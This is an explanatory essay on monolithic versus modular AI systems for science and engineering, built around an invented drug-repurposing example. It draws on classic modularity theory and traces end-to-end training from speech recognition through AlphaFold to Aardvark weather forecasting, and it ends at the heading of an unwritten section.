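# Could one large neural network do science and engineering, or will the work stay divided among parts?

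## What it means for one network, or many parts, to do research

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove theorems, propose drugs and write software. Researchers disagree about what form these systems will have as they take over more of the work of science and engineering. Some expect a single large neural network, a program that learns its task from data, to carry out a whole research project. Others expect the work to stay divided among separate components, such as specialised networks, groups of cooperating programs, outside tools and independent checks. Engineers call the first kind of system monolithic and the second modular.

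Whether one network can do research or the work stays divided affects what forecasters need to track. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists four routes by which AI might go from human-level ability to abilities beyond those of large human organisations: scaling up a human-level system, combining many systems into a collective, finding a new technical paradigm, and using AI to improve AI. The routes can run in parallel, and an obstacle on one may not be an obstacle on another. A forecaster who thinks one network will suffice can mostly watch computing power and the scores of individual models, but one who expects a divided system must also ask how well the parts work together and whether a slow part, such as a laboratory, holds up the rest.

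Very capable AI could be harder to recognise when it arrives if it is made of many parts rather than one network. A company that builds a single such system can test it before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe how general ability could instead first appear in a network of AI programs, none of which has it alone. This "patchwork" may have no clear moment of arrival, so they suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member could solve alone. As a precedent, they cite Eric Drexler's 2019 AI services model, which pictures general AI as a collection of task-focused systems.

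Whether one network or many parts do the research also affects how easily people can check it. The knowledge behind a network's output is spread across billions of numbers, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason why auditing a model's behaviour is difficult. Components that exchange files or messages leave a record that a person can inspect. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that when many programs interact, it is hard to tell which one was responsible for an error.

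A small invented project will make the alternatives concrete. A new viral disease of the lungs appears, and a hospital wants to know whether any existing drug helps against it. The project has four steps:

- read the published papers to learn which proteins the virus depends on;
- propose approved drugs that might block those proteins;
- analyse hospital records to see how infected patients fared if they were already taking one of the drugs for another reason;
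- run an assay, a laboratory test, which here means adding each drug to infected cells and measuring how much virus remains.

The results of the assay may send the project back to the papers for new candidates.

### Networks, tokens, agents and tools

A neural network consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A training program sets them by feeding the network an example, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, and shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples.

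Training usually has stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the network, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the network with narrower examples, or with rewards for good outputs such as correct computer code. A general model is one large network pre-trained on broad data and used for many kinds of task. A specialist model is a network trained or adapted for one domain. The hospital, for example, might use one that estimates how tightly a drug and a protein bind, given their structures.

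Most general models today are language models, which take one sequence of tokens as input and produce another as output. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The input sequence is the model's context, the text and data it can attend to while it works. Every model has a maximum context length, called its context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic.

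A model can hold information in its parameters or in its context. The parameters store what the model learned in training, and they normally stay fixed while it is in use. The context holds the material for the current task. A ten-year-old paper on lung viruses may have shaped the parameters, but the model can use last week's paper on the new disease only if it is in the context.

A language model by itself only turns tokens into tokens. To act, it needs tools, which are anything outside the model that it can call on, such as search engines, programs, or laboratory equipment. An agent is a running instance of a model that takes actions in a loop, with its own working context. Tirmazi and colleagues describe how the loop works. The program around the model first adds a list of the available tools to the context, with each tool's name and the inputs it needs. If the job requires recent papers,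 the model produces a structured request containing the search tool's name and the search terms. The program runs the search, adds the results to the context, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a response without a tool request.

The history of a long project can exceed the model's context window. The surrounding program then has to shorten the history, either by keeping selected pieces or by having the model write a summary. The agent continues from the shortened version, so the model no longer receives anything left out of it.

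### Four places where a system can be modular

A module is a part of a system that people can build, test or replace with little knowledge of the other parts' insides. An interface is the limited channel through which modules exchange information, such as a file, a message or a function call. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, puts the same idea in terms of connections: elements within a module have strong links to one another and weak links to elements elsewhere. Salatiello also gives a formula. A model *f* is modular if, for an input *x*,

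*f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x))*,

where each *m* is a module with its own parameters and *φ* combines their outputs. Taken alone the formula excludes almost nothing, since any function satisfies it with a single module. The work is done by the further conditions: typical modules are specialised, exchange information sparingly, and function largely without one another.

Dividing a task into sub-tasks is also different from dividing the system that performs it, and *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, treats the two separately. The drug project has four steps whether one network performs them all or six programs share a single step. A system can be modular in at least four places.

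Work can be divided inside one network's weights. Designers can build the division in, as in a "mixture of experts", where a small routing component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Division can also emerge in training without anyone planning it. In the hospital's case, one group of weights might mostly handle chemistry and another statistics. The staff wouldn't notice, because they would still have one model with one input and one output. Such a group counts as a module if someone could test or replace it while leaving the rest alone.

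**Between separately trained models.** Here the hospital uses a general model to read the papers and propose drugs, then passes the list to a specialist model that estimates binding. The interface is narrow because the specialist takes in only drug and protein structures and returns only scores. Another laboratory could have built the specialist, and the hospital could later replace it with a better one without changing the general model. End-to-end training could also adjust both networks at once, using errors in the final ranking of drugs. This tends to blur the boundary between them, since each network may come to depend on peculiarities of the other.

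**A task can be divided among several agents running the same model.** In a multi-agent system, agents exchange messages, and often one of them, the orchestrator, hands out subtasks and combines the results. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, which search in parallel, each with its own context, and send back condensed findings. For the drug project, one agent could read papers while another analysed records. If both run on the same general model, they have identical parameters, and so the same learned knowledge and probably many of the same blind spots. They differ in their instructions, tools and contexts. Because their contexts differ, information can be lost when one agent's work is summarised for another, which is called handoff loss. For example, if the reading agent finds that one candidate drug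 is dangerous for patients with kidney disease but leaves this out of its summary, the agent analysing the records will have no reason to look at kidney patients separately.

The distinction between one agent and several is not always sharp. Tirmazi and colleagues proved that shortening a context by summarizing it is equivalent to a standard problem in communication theory, in which one party sends another a single message of limited length and the receiver must answer questions from that message alone. A single agent that works for long enough has to pass such messages to its own later steps.

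Work can be divided between a model and the tools, checkers, instruments and people around it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) splits a working system into four elements: the model, the "harness" (the software that builds the model's context and carries out its requests), the environment in which the model acts, and the user or institution that gives it a goal and authority. The paper stresses that a model's reported performance is often a property of the whole system, because changing the available commands can change the results while the weights stay the same. Outside parts also change what the model has to learn. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a model with a search tool needs to learn how to write a good query instead of memorising facts.

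An independent checker is a component that tests a result by a method separate from the one that produced it. The assay is an independent checker because how cells in a dish respond to the drug doesn't depend on the argument for choosing it. A second agent that rereads the argument using the same model is a weaker check, since the model may make the same mistake again.

These four kinds of division combine freely, so a system can be monolithic in one respect and modular in another:

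| Arrangement of the drug project | Trained networks | Agents | Outside parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent receives all papers and records in its context, does all the thinking and orders the assay | 1 | 1 | Laboratory |
| An orchestrator and four other agents, all on one general model, share the steps | 1 | 5 | Laboratory |
| One agent on a general model calls the specialist model for binding estimates | 2 | 1 | Laboratory |
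| One agent on a general model uses a search engine and a statistics program, and a pharmacologist approves each drug before the assay | 1 | 1 | Search engine, statistics program, pharmacologist, laboratory |

Only the top row is strictly a monolithic system, meaning that one trained network does the whole task and no separately built part does any of the reasoning. Using a laboratory doesn't change this, because the laboratory supplies only measurements. The five agents share one set of parameters but have separate contexts, so they can be counted as one network or as five parts. The system with the specialist model has one agent but two networks. Any row might also involve division inside the weights, which the table cannot show.

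Common terms tend to hide these differences. AIhub's *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024) defines a compound system as one that uses multiple interacting components, "including multiple calls to models, retrievers, or external tools". All the arrangements below the top row would probably qualify. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an AI scientist as a federation of modules, including a literature interface, a hypothesis generator, a simulation environment and laboratory controls, but this list of jobs doesn't specify how many networks would do them.

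### Three claims about one network

"One network can do research" may mean that one network could do it in principle, will in fact do it, or should do it.

The claim that one network could in principle do research is about what is possible given enough data, computing power and training. It can only cover the thinking, because a network can't grow cells in a dish, though it might choose the assay, specify the doses and interpret the readings. A proof that some necessary step is beyond any single network would refute the claim, but the high price of such a network would not.

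Whether the work will stay divided depends partly on price, habit, competition and the tools that already exist. Even if a network could compare fifty thousand patient records token by token, a hospital might still use a statistics program for the arithmetic because it is cheap and exact. A forecast also needs to specify a date and a task. Someone could consistently expect divided systems for drug discovery in 2028 and single networks in 2040, or single networks for mathematics and divided systems for laboratory work.

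Dividing the work among separate parts lets the pharmacologist intervene partway through, but a single context might have kept the warning about kidney disease that the summary left out. The hospital's choice should depend on which failures it most wants to avoid.

Writers often move between these claims without saying so. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of agent systems, disputes that scaling a single model is sufficient for general AI, which is a claim about possibility. It also argues that agent systems are more efficient, and describes them in its title as a "foreseeable pathway", which is closer to a forecast. Even if agent systems are more efficient, a large enough single model could still achieve general AI.

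The phrase "modularity is the safer bet" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that modular systems are more likely to prevail or that a modular design carries less risk, and a person can hold either opinion without the other. Someone might expect networks of agents to win on cost but be alarmed because nobody would be clearly answerable for what the agents did. Someone else might expect single neural networks to win and therefore want a law requiring separate checkers.

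Under the design meaning, we also have to say which risk we want to reduce. The hospital could waste a month in the laboratory or give patients a harmful drug, and the arrangement that best guards against one may do little about the other. If the hospital keeps its pharmacologist to protect patients, it is making a bet about design rather than predicting what other hospitals will use in ten years.

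## Why complex work was divided before AI: theories from 1962 to the 2000s

People divided complex work among departments, subcontractors and pieces of software long before AI, and between 1962 and the 2000s several researchers tried to explain why. Many arguments for building AI from separate parts use the same explanations. But some of these explanations depend on the limits of human workers and may not apply to a large neural network.

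### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon observed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems tend to consist of parts within parts. For example, cells form tissues, which form organs, and employees form departments, which form a firm. Interactions in such systems are usually much stronger within parts than between them. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible.

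His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ from one another. After a few days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

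Let *r<sub>ij</sub>* be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of difference between them. If we list the cubicles room by room and write these rates in a square table, the large numbers fall into blocks along the diagonal, one for each room. Every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number *ε*. In the short run, each room therefore behaves almost as if the other rooms did not exist, and in the long run the others affect it only through an aggregate, here each room's average temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change.

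A designer can therefore use near-decomposability to judge when a narrow interface is enough. In the hospital's drug project, the agent that reads papers can hand over a bare list of drugs if nothing else in the papers matters to the later steps. The warning about kidney disease makes the interaction between the steps more than weak, so a bare list would be too narrow.

Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he thought such systems were common in nature. He cited bond energies as evidence. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule together typically have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds, which often act between molecules, have about 10. Economies fit the pattern less well because, although the price of most goods depends mainly on the prices of a few others, consumption is strongly linked to most industries.

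### The two watchmakers

Simon told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why such systems are common. Each builds watches of 1,000 parts, and phone calls often interrupt them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora first joins parts into stable units of ten, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and then joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

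Let *p* be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker is adding one part. To finish a unit of *n* parts, he needs *n* uninterrupted steps in a row. Write *E(n)* for the expected number of steps this takes, including the wasted ones. He must first get *n* − 1 steps in a row and then take one more, and with probability *p* that last step fails and he is back at the beginning. So *E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p·E(n)*. Starting from *E(0) = 0*, this gives

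*E(n) = ((1 − p)<sup>−n</sup> − 1) / p*.

With a 1% chance of interruption at each step, Tempus needs an average of about 2,316,000 steps to complete 1,000 in a row without interruption. Hora has 111 units to complete (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), which take an average of 10.57 steps each, or about 1,174 in total. Tempus therefore takes about 1,974 times as long.

Simon's own figure was about 4,000. He counted five steps for each of Hora's attempts at a unit. An interrupted attempt takes roughly that many, but nine attempts in ten succeed and take the full ten steps. Counting only five nearly halves Hora's work, and rounding accounts for the rest of the difference.

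Hora's advantage depends heavily on the chance of interruption. At 0.1% instead of 1%, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. Below roughly one interruption in 5,000 steps, Tempus is faster, because Hora needs 1,110 steps even without interruptions. But if the chance of interruption is 0.1% and the watch has 10,000 parts, Tempus again takes almost 2,000 times as long. A more reliable worker can therefore manage without subassemblies on tasks of a given length, but will need them again on longer tasks.

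Simon applied the same idea to solving problems. In his example, a safe has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and will need about 500. Similarly, someone searching for a proof can keep any partial result they recognise as progress and search onward from there, so the result works like one of Hora's stable units.

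### Hidden decisions and copied organisations

Simon explained why division helps, but an engineer also has to decide where to divide. David Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for the same small program, which makes an index from lines of text. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, then lists the resulting versions of all the lines in alphabetical order. The line "lung virus drugs" produces the entries "drugs lung virus", "lung virus drugs" and "virus drugs lung", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

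One design follows a flowchart, with a module for each step (reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing) and another to control the sequence. All the modules work on shared tables in memory, so whoever writes a module has to know how the tables are laid out. Parnas reported that small experiments suggested most programmers would divide the program roughly this way.

In his alternative, each module hides a decision that the designers might later want to change. Only the line storage module contains the details of how the text is stored in memory. Any other module that needs a character, such as the third character of the second word of a line, has to get it through line storage. Parnas called this principle information hiding.

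He then went through five changes that the designers might want to make:

- A new input format affects one module in either design.
- Moving some of the lines out of main memory affects every module in the flowchart design, but only line storage in the alternative.
- The same is true of packing the characters differently.
- Storing the shifted lines in full, instead of recording where each one starts, affects three modules in the flowchart design and one in the alternative.
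- Sorting entries only when someone needs them is awkward in the flowchart design, because the printing module expects a finished list. In the alternative it affects only the sorting module.

The four steps of the hospital's drug project also form a flowchart. If all four refer to drugs by brand name and the hospital switches to chemical structures, the staff must change every step. Under Parnas's principle, they would put drug naming in its own module.

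Parnas noted that the two designs might produce the same program once it was running. The division would then exist only in the versions that people read and change. He proposed a tool that would merge the modules in the final code, because constant calls between modules could make the program slow. The benefits he expected from modules help the builders but do not improve the finished index. Builders could work in separate groups with little communication, change one module without touching the others, and study the system one piece at a time.

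Four years earlier, Melvin Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, had argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structure, a claim now known as Conway's law. He reasoned that if two parts of a system exchange information, the groups that designed them must have communicated to agree on an interface. In one of his examples, an organisation had eight people to write two compilers, which are programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions. The five people assigned to the compiler for the language COBOL produced one that ran in five phases, and the three assigned to the ALGOL compiler produced one that ran in three.

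Conway also explained why communication in large organisations is limited. The number of possible pairs is roughly half the square of the number of people, so there are 28 pairs among eight people and 4,950 among a hundred. Managers have to restrict who talks to whom so that people can get work done. Organisations keep adding people anyway, partly because designers delegate when a system becomes almost too complex for them to understand, and partly because a manager who misses a deadline with money unspent looks negligent. Conway thought that two well-chosen people working for a year would produce a better system than a hundred people working for a week.

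His evidence was a handful of anecdotes, and he admitted in a note that the law might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation between groups. But if it is even partly right, an existing system may have many parts only because many teams built it, so the number of parts is weak evidence that the task required them.

### Modules as options

The business scholars Kim Clark and Carliss Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, gave a reason for modules that doesn't depend on how much the builders understand. They compared a module to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. A company that develops a new version of a module can adopt it if it is better and otherwise keep the old one. A failed experiment costs only what the company spent on it, so the more the results vary, the more the option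 is worth. The value also depends on the cost of each experiment and on the module's "visibility", roughly how much of the rest of the system a change in it would affect. The division is worthwhile if these values, added up for all the modules, exceed the cost of creating the modular design.

A small calculation shows how large the gain can be. Suppose a device has ten modules and its quality is the sum of their qualities. The quality of each new version of a module is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. A team has enough money to build ten versions of each module.

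If the team can judge only complete devices, it assembles ten and keeps the best. The quality of a complete device has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the team gains about 4.9 points. If it can judge each module separately, it keeps the best of the ten versions of each and gains 10 × 1.54, or 15.4 points, which is √10 times as much for the same number of modules built. To gain as much by judging only complete devices, the team would have to build about a million.

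The calculation favors modules by assuming that a test of one module reliably predicts its contribution to the device, and that any version of one module works with any version of another. When quality depends on how well the modules fit together, the best battery may be a poor match for the best motor, and the team must again judge complete devices. Testing and designing the interfaces also cost money.

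### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) explained why researchers have become more specialized. Nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge, and people absorb information at a limited rate, so the frontier takes longer to reach as knowledge accumulates. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves less of their lives for research, or they can learn a narrower field, which makes them dependent on colleagues. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture, but they didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

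In Jones's model, the cost of an education is *(b·D)<sup>ε</sup>*, where *b* is the breadth of what a person learns, *D* is the depth of knowledge in the field, and *ε* is a positive constant. If the depth doubles and people spend the same on education, the breadth must halve.

Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose 35%, from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, though Jones could find birth dates for only a non-random subset of them. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch technical fields between patents, which Jones interpreted as a 6% increase in specialisation per decade. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2010) found that innovators were productive over a narrowing span of their lives. They started later and did not make up for it by producing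 more after early middle age.

Comparisons between fields are better evidence for the burden of knowledge than the growth of teams over time, which might have had other causes, such as cheaper travel and communication. Jones estimated the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and solo inventors with such patents were less likely to switch fields. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But the average age at first invention was about 29 in almost every field. This fits Jones's model, in which people won't enter a field that demands more years of study unless it pays more, so deeper fields end up with narrower specialists instead of older beginners. The similarity in ages is a little less striking because Jones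 counted only first inventions made between the ages of 25 and 35, which limited how much the averages could differ.

### Which reasons would apply to one large network

*Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (Baldwin and Clark, 2006) lists three purposes of dividing a design: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to allow for an uncertain future. Each can involve both the worker and the task. For instance, according to *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), researchers recommend modular designs when a system has so many interdependent elements that designing it as a whole is almost impossible. That difficulty may depend partly on the designer, and a different kind of designer may be able to design as a whole a system that a committee could not.

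| Reason for dividing the work | Put forward by | Rests on | If the worker were one very large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can keep the whole design in mind | Parnas, Conway | Human memory | Weaker, but returns when a project exceeds the network's context |
| One life is too short to learn every field | Jones | Human lifespan | Mostly disappears |
| Each person can talk to only a few others | Simon, Conway | Slow speech | Disappears inside the network, but returns between agents |
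| An interruption or error destroys unfinished work | Simon | The task | Survives |
| A team can try many versions of each part and keep the best | Clark and Baldwin | The task | Survives |
| The parts of the problem have little to do with one another | Simon | The task, or how people describe it | Disputed |

Lifespan is the clearest example of a limit that applies to people but not to neural networks. Salatiello estimates that an above-average reader would need between 5,000 and 50,000 years to read the training text of a current language model. A network trained on that much text may still be worse at chemistry than a specialist model, but lack of reading time would not be the reason.

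A single neural network only partly avoids the problem of slow speech, because it can run as many agents at once. Within one agent, a fact about kidneys can influence a judgement about statistics without a message, but somebody has to decide what to pass between agents. Conway's count of the pairs that might need to communicate is the same for a hundred agents as for a hundred people.

The reasons based on the task still hold, but they require less division than they may seem to. Both of Simon's watchmakers work alone. Hora succeeds because he builds stable units, and a single network could do the same by saving each proved lemma or tested piece of code before continuing. It could also write ten versions of every module and keep the best, if it had a reliable way to test them. Interruptions, errors and the value of repeated trials are therefore reasons to divide the work into pieces that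 can be finished and tested separately, but much weaker reasons to give those pieces to different workers. However, ten versions from the same network might all resemble one another. The gain in Clark and Baldwin's argument comes from variation, so separately trained networks might be worth having for that reason alone.

A network that could rewrite a whole program in minutes might not need information hiding to confine each change to one module. But every rewritten module is another chance for error, and people who have to check the program will still find it easier to study in pieces.

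If the parts of a problem interact only sparsely, that could justify assigning them to separate specialists as well as solving them separately. For example, if the details of chemistry have almost no bearing on the details of statistics, a network gains little from learning both, and two specialists that exchange a little information should do as well as one network that learned both. Drexler similarly argued in 2019 that the links between competencies are sparse.

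Simon himself raised an objection to this reason. If some important systems are complex but not hierarchical, he wrote, people may largely fail to observe or understand them, because following all the interactions would exceed human memory and powers of calculation. So the world might look nearly decomposable only because people notice the parts that are. He did not try to settle the question, but he thought there was at least half the truth in the watchmaker argument that complex things tend to form out of stable parts.

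The objection is weak when applied to the building or the molecules, because heat flows and bond energies can be measured whether or not anyone finds them convenient to describe. It is stronger when applied to the boundaries between sciences, because if Conway was right about organisations, universities with separate departments will tend to produce separate theories, even where the phenomena are closely connected.

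Simon also described how people draw a face. They begin with the outline, add the eyes, nose and mouth, and then fill in the details of each. Untrained people usually lose the relation between a detail of the eye and a detail of the mouth, because this procedure has no place for it, but a trained artist keeps it. A very large network might likewise learn connections between details of distant fields that no textbook has room for, though there may equally be few to learn. Some evidence comes from experiments on when networks become modular through training alone.

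## How end-to-end training replaced hand-built pipelines, from the 1990s to the 2020s

In the 1990s, engineers built most systems for recognising speech or translating text as pipelines, in which each stage did one job and passed its result to the next. A pipeline missed any connection between distant stages unless its designer had provided for it. Over the next thirty years, researchers replaced many pipelines with networks trained end to end. In end-to-end training, a program adjusts the whole system at once using errors in its final output, and nobody specifies the intermediate steps.

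### From sound to text

A speech recogniser of the 1990s first cut a recording into about a hundred short slices per second and reduced each slice to a few dozen numbers describing its mix of high and low frequencies. An acoustic model estimated how well each slice matched each phoneme, one of the basic sounds of a language. A pronunciation dictionary, mostly written by hand, listed the phonemes in each word. A language model, based on counts of word sequences in a large collection of text, estimated how likely people were to say a given sentence. Finally, a search program looked for the words *W* that maximised

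*P(X | W) × P(W)*,

where *X* is the recording in its reduced form. The acoustic model and the dictionary supplied the first factor, and the language model supplied the second. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound almost the same, for example, so the choice between them depended mainly on the language model.

Engineers trained the acoustic model to match sounds, but better matching did not always produce better transcripts. The early stages also discarded information that later stages could not recover. For example, the usual method of reducing the audio removed most of the speaker's pitch, which matters little for telling English words apart but distinguishes many words in Mandarin.

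Neural networks entered this pipeline one stage at a time. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), neural network pioneer Yann LeCun recalls that almost every speech recogniser on mobile phones used a neural network within eighteen months of the first successful papers. At that point the network usually replaced only the acoustic model. Later in the 2010s, researchers used recordings paired with transcripts to train single networks to turn sound directly into letters or pieces of words. These networks need no dictionary and no information about phonemes.

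### How an error reaches every stage

The method rests on the chain rule of calculus, which gives the effect of an early stage on the final error by multiplying the effects of the stages in between. A system with two stages and one weight in each is enough to show it. The first stage computes *h = a·x*, the second computes *y = b·h*, and the error is *L = ½(y − t)²*, where *t* is the correct output. Then

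*∂L/∂b = (y − t)·h* and *∂L/∂a = (y − t)·b·x*.

Suppose *x* is 1, *t* is 6, and both weights are 2. The output is 4, which is too low, and both derivatives equal −4. To reduce the error, the training program subtracts a tenth of each derivative from its weight. Both weights become 2.4, and the output rises to 5.76. Both stages have improved, although nobody specified a correct value for *h*.

End-to-end training works only if small changes in one stage cause gradual changes in the next. If a speech recognizer's acoustic stage passed on only its best phoneme, a slight change in its estimates would usually leave that choice the same, and the derivative would be zero. Designers therefore have stages pass on long lists of numbers instead of firm decisions. If pitch helps identify the words, training to reduce transcript errors will strengthen the weights that carry pitch. The network may still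 discard information, but what it discards depends on the final output rather than on a designer's guess.

The stages of a pipeline can stay separate and still be trained together. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues described a bank cheque reader with separate modules for finding the amount, cutting it into characters and recognising them. They trained these modules together to read the amount correctly.

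Machine translation, like speech recognition, moved from pipelines to single networks. Systems of the 2000s matched words in sentences with words in their translations, extracted a table of phrases and their likely translations, and used separate components for word order and fluency. They often failed to make words agree when they were far apart. From about 2014, researchers trained single networks directly on sentences paired with their translations, and Google began moving its translation service to such a network in 2016.

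### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

Unlike speech and translation, which are skills most people have, predicting a protein's shape is a research problem, and specialists had built pipelines for it over decades. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Every two years, researchers test their predictions in a competition called CASP, using shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet made public. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of residues in the right place. According to Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a score of 70 means that the overall shape is correct, and 90 means that the atomic details are too.

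DeepMind entered its first version of AlphaFold in a prediction contest in 2018, and *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. Search programs collected the sequences of related proteins, which are informative about structure because residues that touch tend to mutate together. Other programs condensed these sequences into statistics, from which a neural network estimated the distance between each pair of residues. According to *Deep Learning in Proteomics*, a separate procedure then turned the estimates into a score for candidate shapes, added terms for the angles of the chain and for colliding atoms, and adjusted the angles until the score stopped improving.

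The network was trained only to predict distances between residues. It could predict distances that contradicted one another, such as 4, 4 and 10 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) between three residues, which cannot form a triangle. The later procedure had to find a shape that compromised between the distances, and training never used errors in that shape to correct the network.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, which takes in the related sequences directly and produces the coordinates of the atoms. Its main part keeps a table with an entry for every pair of residues. It repeatedly revises each entry using the entries for the other two sides of the triangles that the pair forms with a third residue, which pushes the distances towards consistency. A "structure module" then places the residues in space.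 Training compares the predicted positions of the atoms with the true ones and passes the error back through both parts.

| CASP competition | System | Median score, all proteins | Median score, hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AlphaFold | 68.5 | 58.9 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 92.4 | 87 |

The two competitions used different proteins, but AlphaFold 2 was also far more accurate than its rivals on the same proteins. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry.

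It is harder to say how much of this came from end-to-end training. The network's design was also new, and DeepMind enlarged the training data with about 350,000 structures predicted by an earlier version. AlQuraishi had built an end-to-end system in 2019, but Jumper and colleagues noted that the early networks that predicted coordinates directly were less accurate than the hand-built pipelines, so end-to-end training was not enough by itself. AlphaFold 2 was trained on several intermediate errors as well as the error in the final shape, so its training was not purely end to end either. One of these intermediate errors was for predicting the distances between residues. The network still had to predict the distances that had formed the interface in 2018, but it could now pass on other information too.

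Several jobs stayed outside the network. Standard programs still search databases for related sequences and similar known structures, and a physics program removes small violations of chemistry from the finished shape. The physics program does not raise the score, but the sequence search is essential. Accuracy falls substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences, and removing two of the databases lowered the average score by 6.1 points.

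Competitors have continued to improve these outside parts. In the 2024 competition, the best single entry for individual proteins did slightly better than AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's next version. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the entry's makers had put major emphasis on assembling the related sequences. Choosing among predictions matters too. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* compared systems on 12 proteins, using the same score on a scale from 0 to 1. The team's copy of AlphaFold 3 averaged 0.838 for the structure it ranked highest and 0.870 for the best of its top five. Always picking the best of the five would therefore have raised the average by 0.032, more than twice the 0.013 difference between the team's copies of AlphaFold 2 and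 AlphaFold 3.

### Weather forecasts straight from observations

A conventional weather forecast comes from a longer chain of programs:

- Programs convert some raw satellite signals into quantities such as wind speed.
- A "data assimilation" system combines the observations with the previous forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere.
- A simulation calculates how that state will develop, using the equations of fluid motion and heat.
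- Regional simulations and statistical corrections turn the global forecast into local ones. In the United States, human forecasters produce the final version after looking at the results of more than 30 models.

Machine learning first replaced single links in the forecasting chain, especially the simulation. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (Vaughan, Markou and colleagues, 2024) quotes an expert who thought at the start of that year that full end-to-end systems were "probably many years in the future". The published version, under the same title (Allen, Markou and colleagues, 2025), presents Aardvark Weather, a system that replaces the whole chain. An encoder turns observations into a global grid of temperatures, winds and other quantities. A processor predicts the grid 24 hours later, and the system feeds each prediction back into the processor to forecast further ahead. A decoder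 turns the grid into forecasts for particular weather stations.

Aardvark uses about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems and produces a full forecast in about one second on four graphics processors. For data assimilation and simulation alone, the leading European system needs the equivalent of one supercomputer node running for roughly 1,000 hours. On data from 2018, Aardvark's global forecasts matched or beat the main American system's for most quantities and lead times, and came close to the European system's for most quantities. However, Aardvark's grid is much coarser than either system's, and its forecasts blur fine detail at longer lead times.

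The older pipeline also helped to train its replacement, Aardvark, which needs no conventional forecast when it runs. Many instruments have only short records, so the team first trained the encoder and the processor on a reconstruction of past weather that the European forecasting centre had produced with a conventional system. They then trained the decoder, and finally adjusted all three modules together.

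Aardvark is better evidence about joint training than AlphaFold because the team could compare the same system before and after that last step. For temperature one day ahead, joint adjustment cut the error by 6% worldwide and by 3% in the United States. For wind, the improvement was 1–2% in every region but the Pacific. Part of the gain may have come from concentrating on one quantity and one period. Even so, the team points out that the latest update of the European system improved its surface forecasts by 2–6% and took a large group of scientists more than a year. The interfaces between Aardvark's modules were reducing its accuracy, though by far less than the difference between the two AlphaFolds might suggest.

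### The Bitter Lesson

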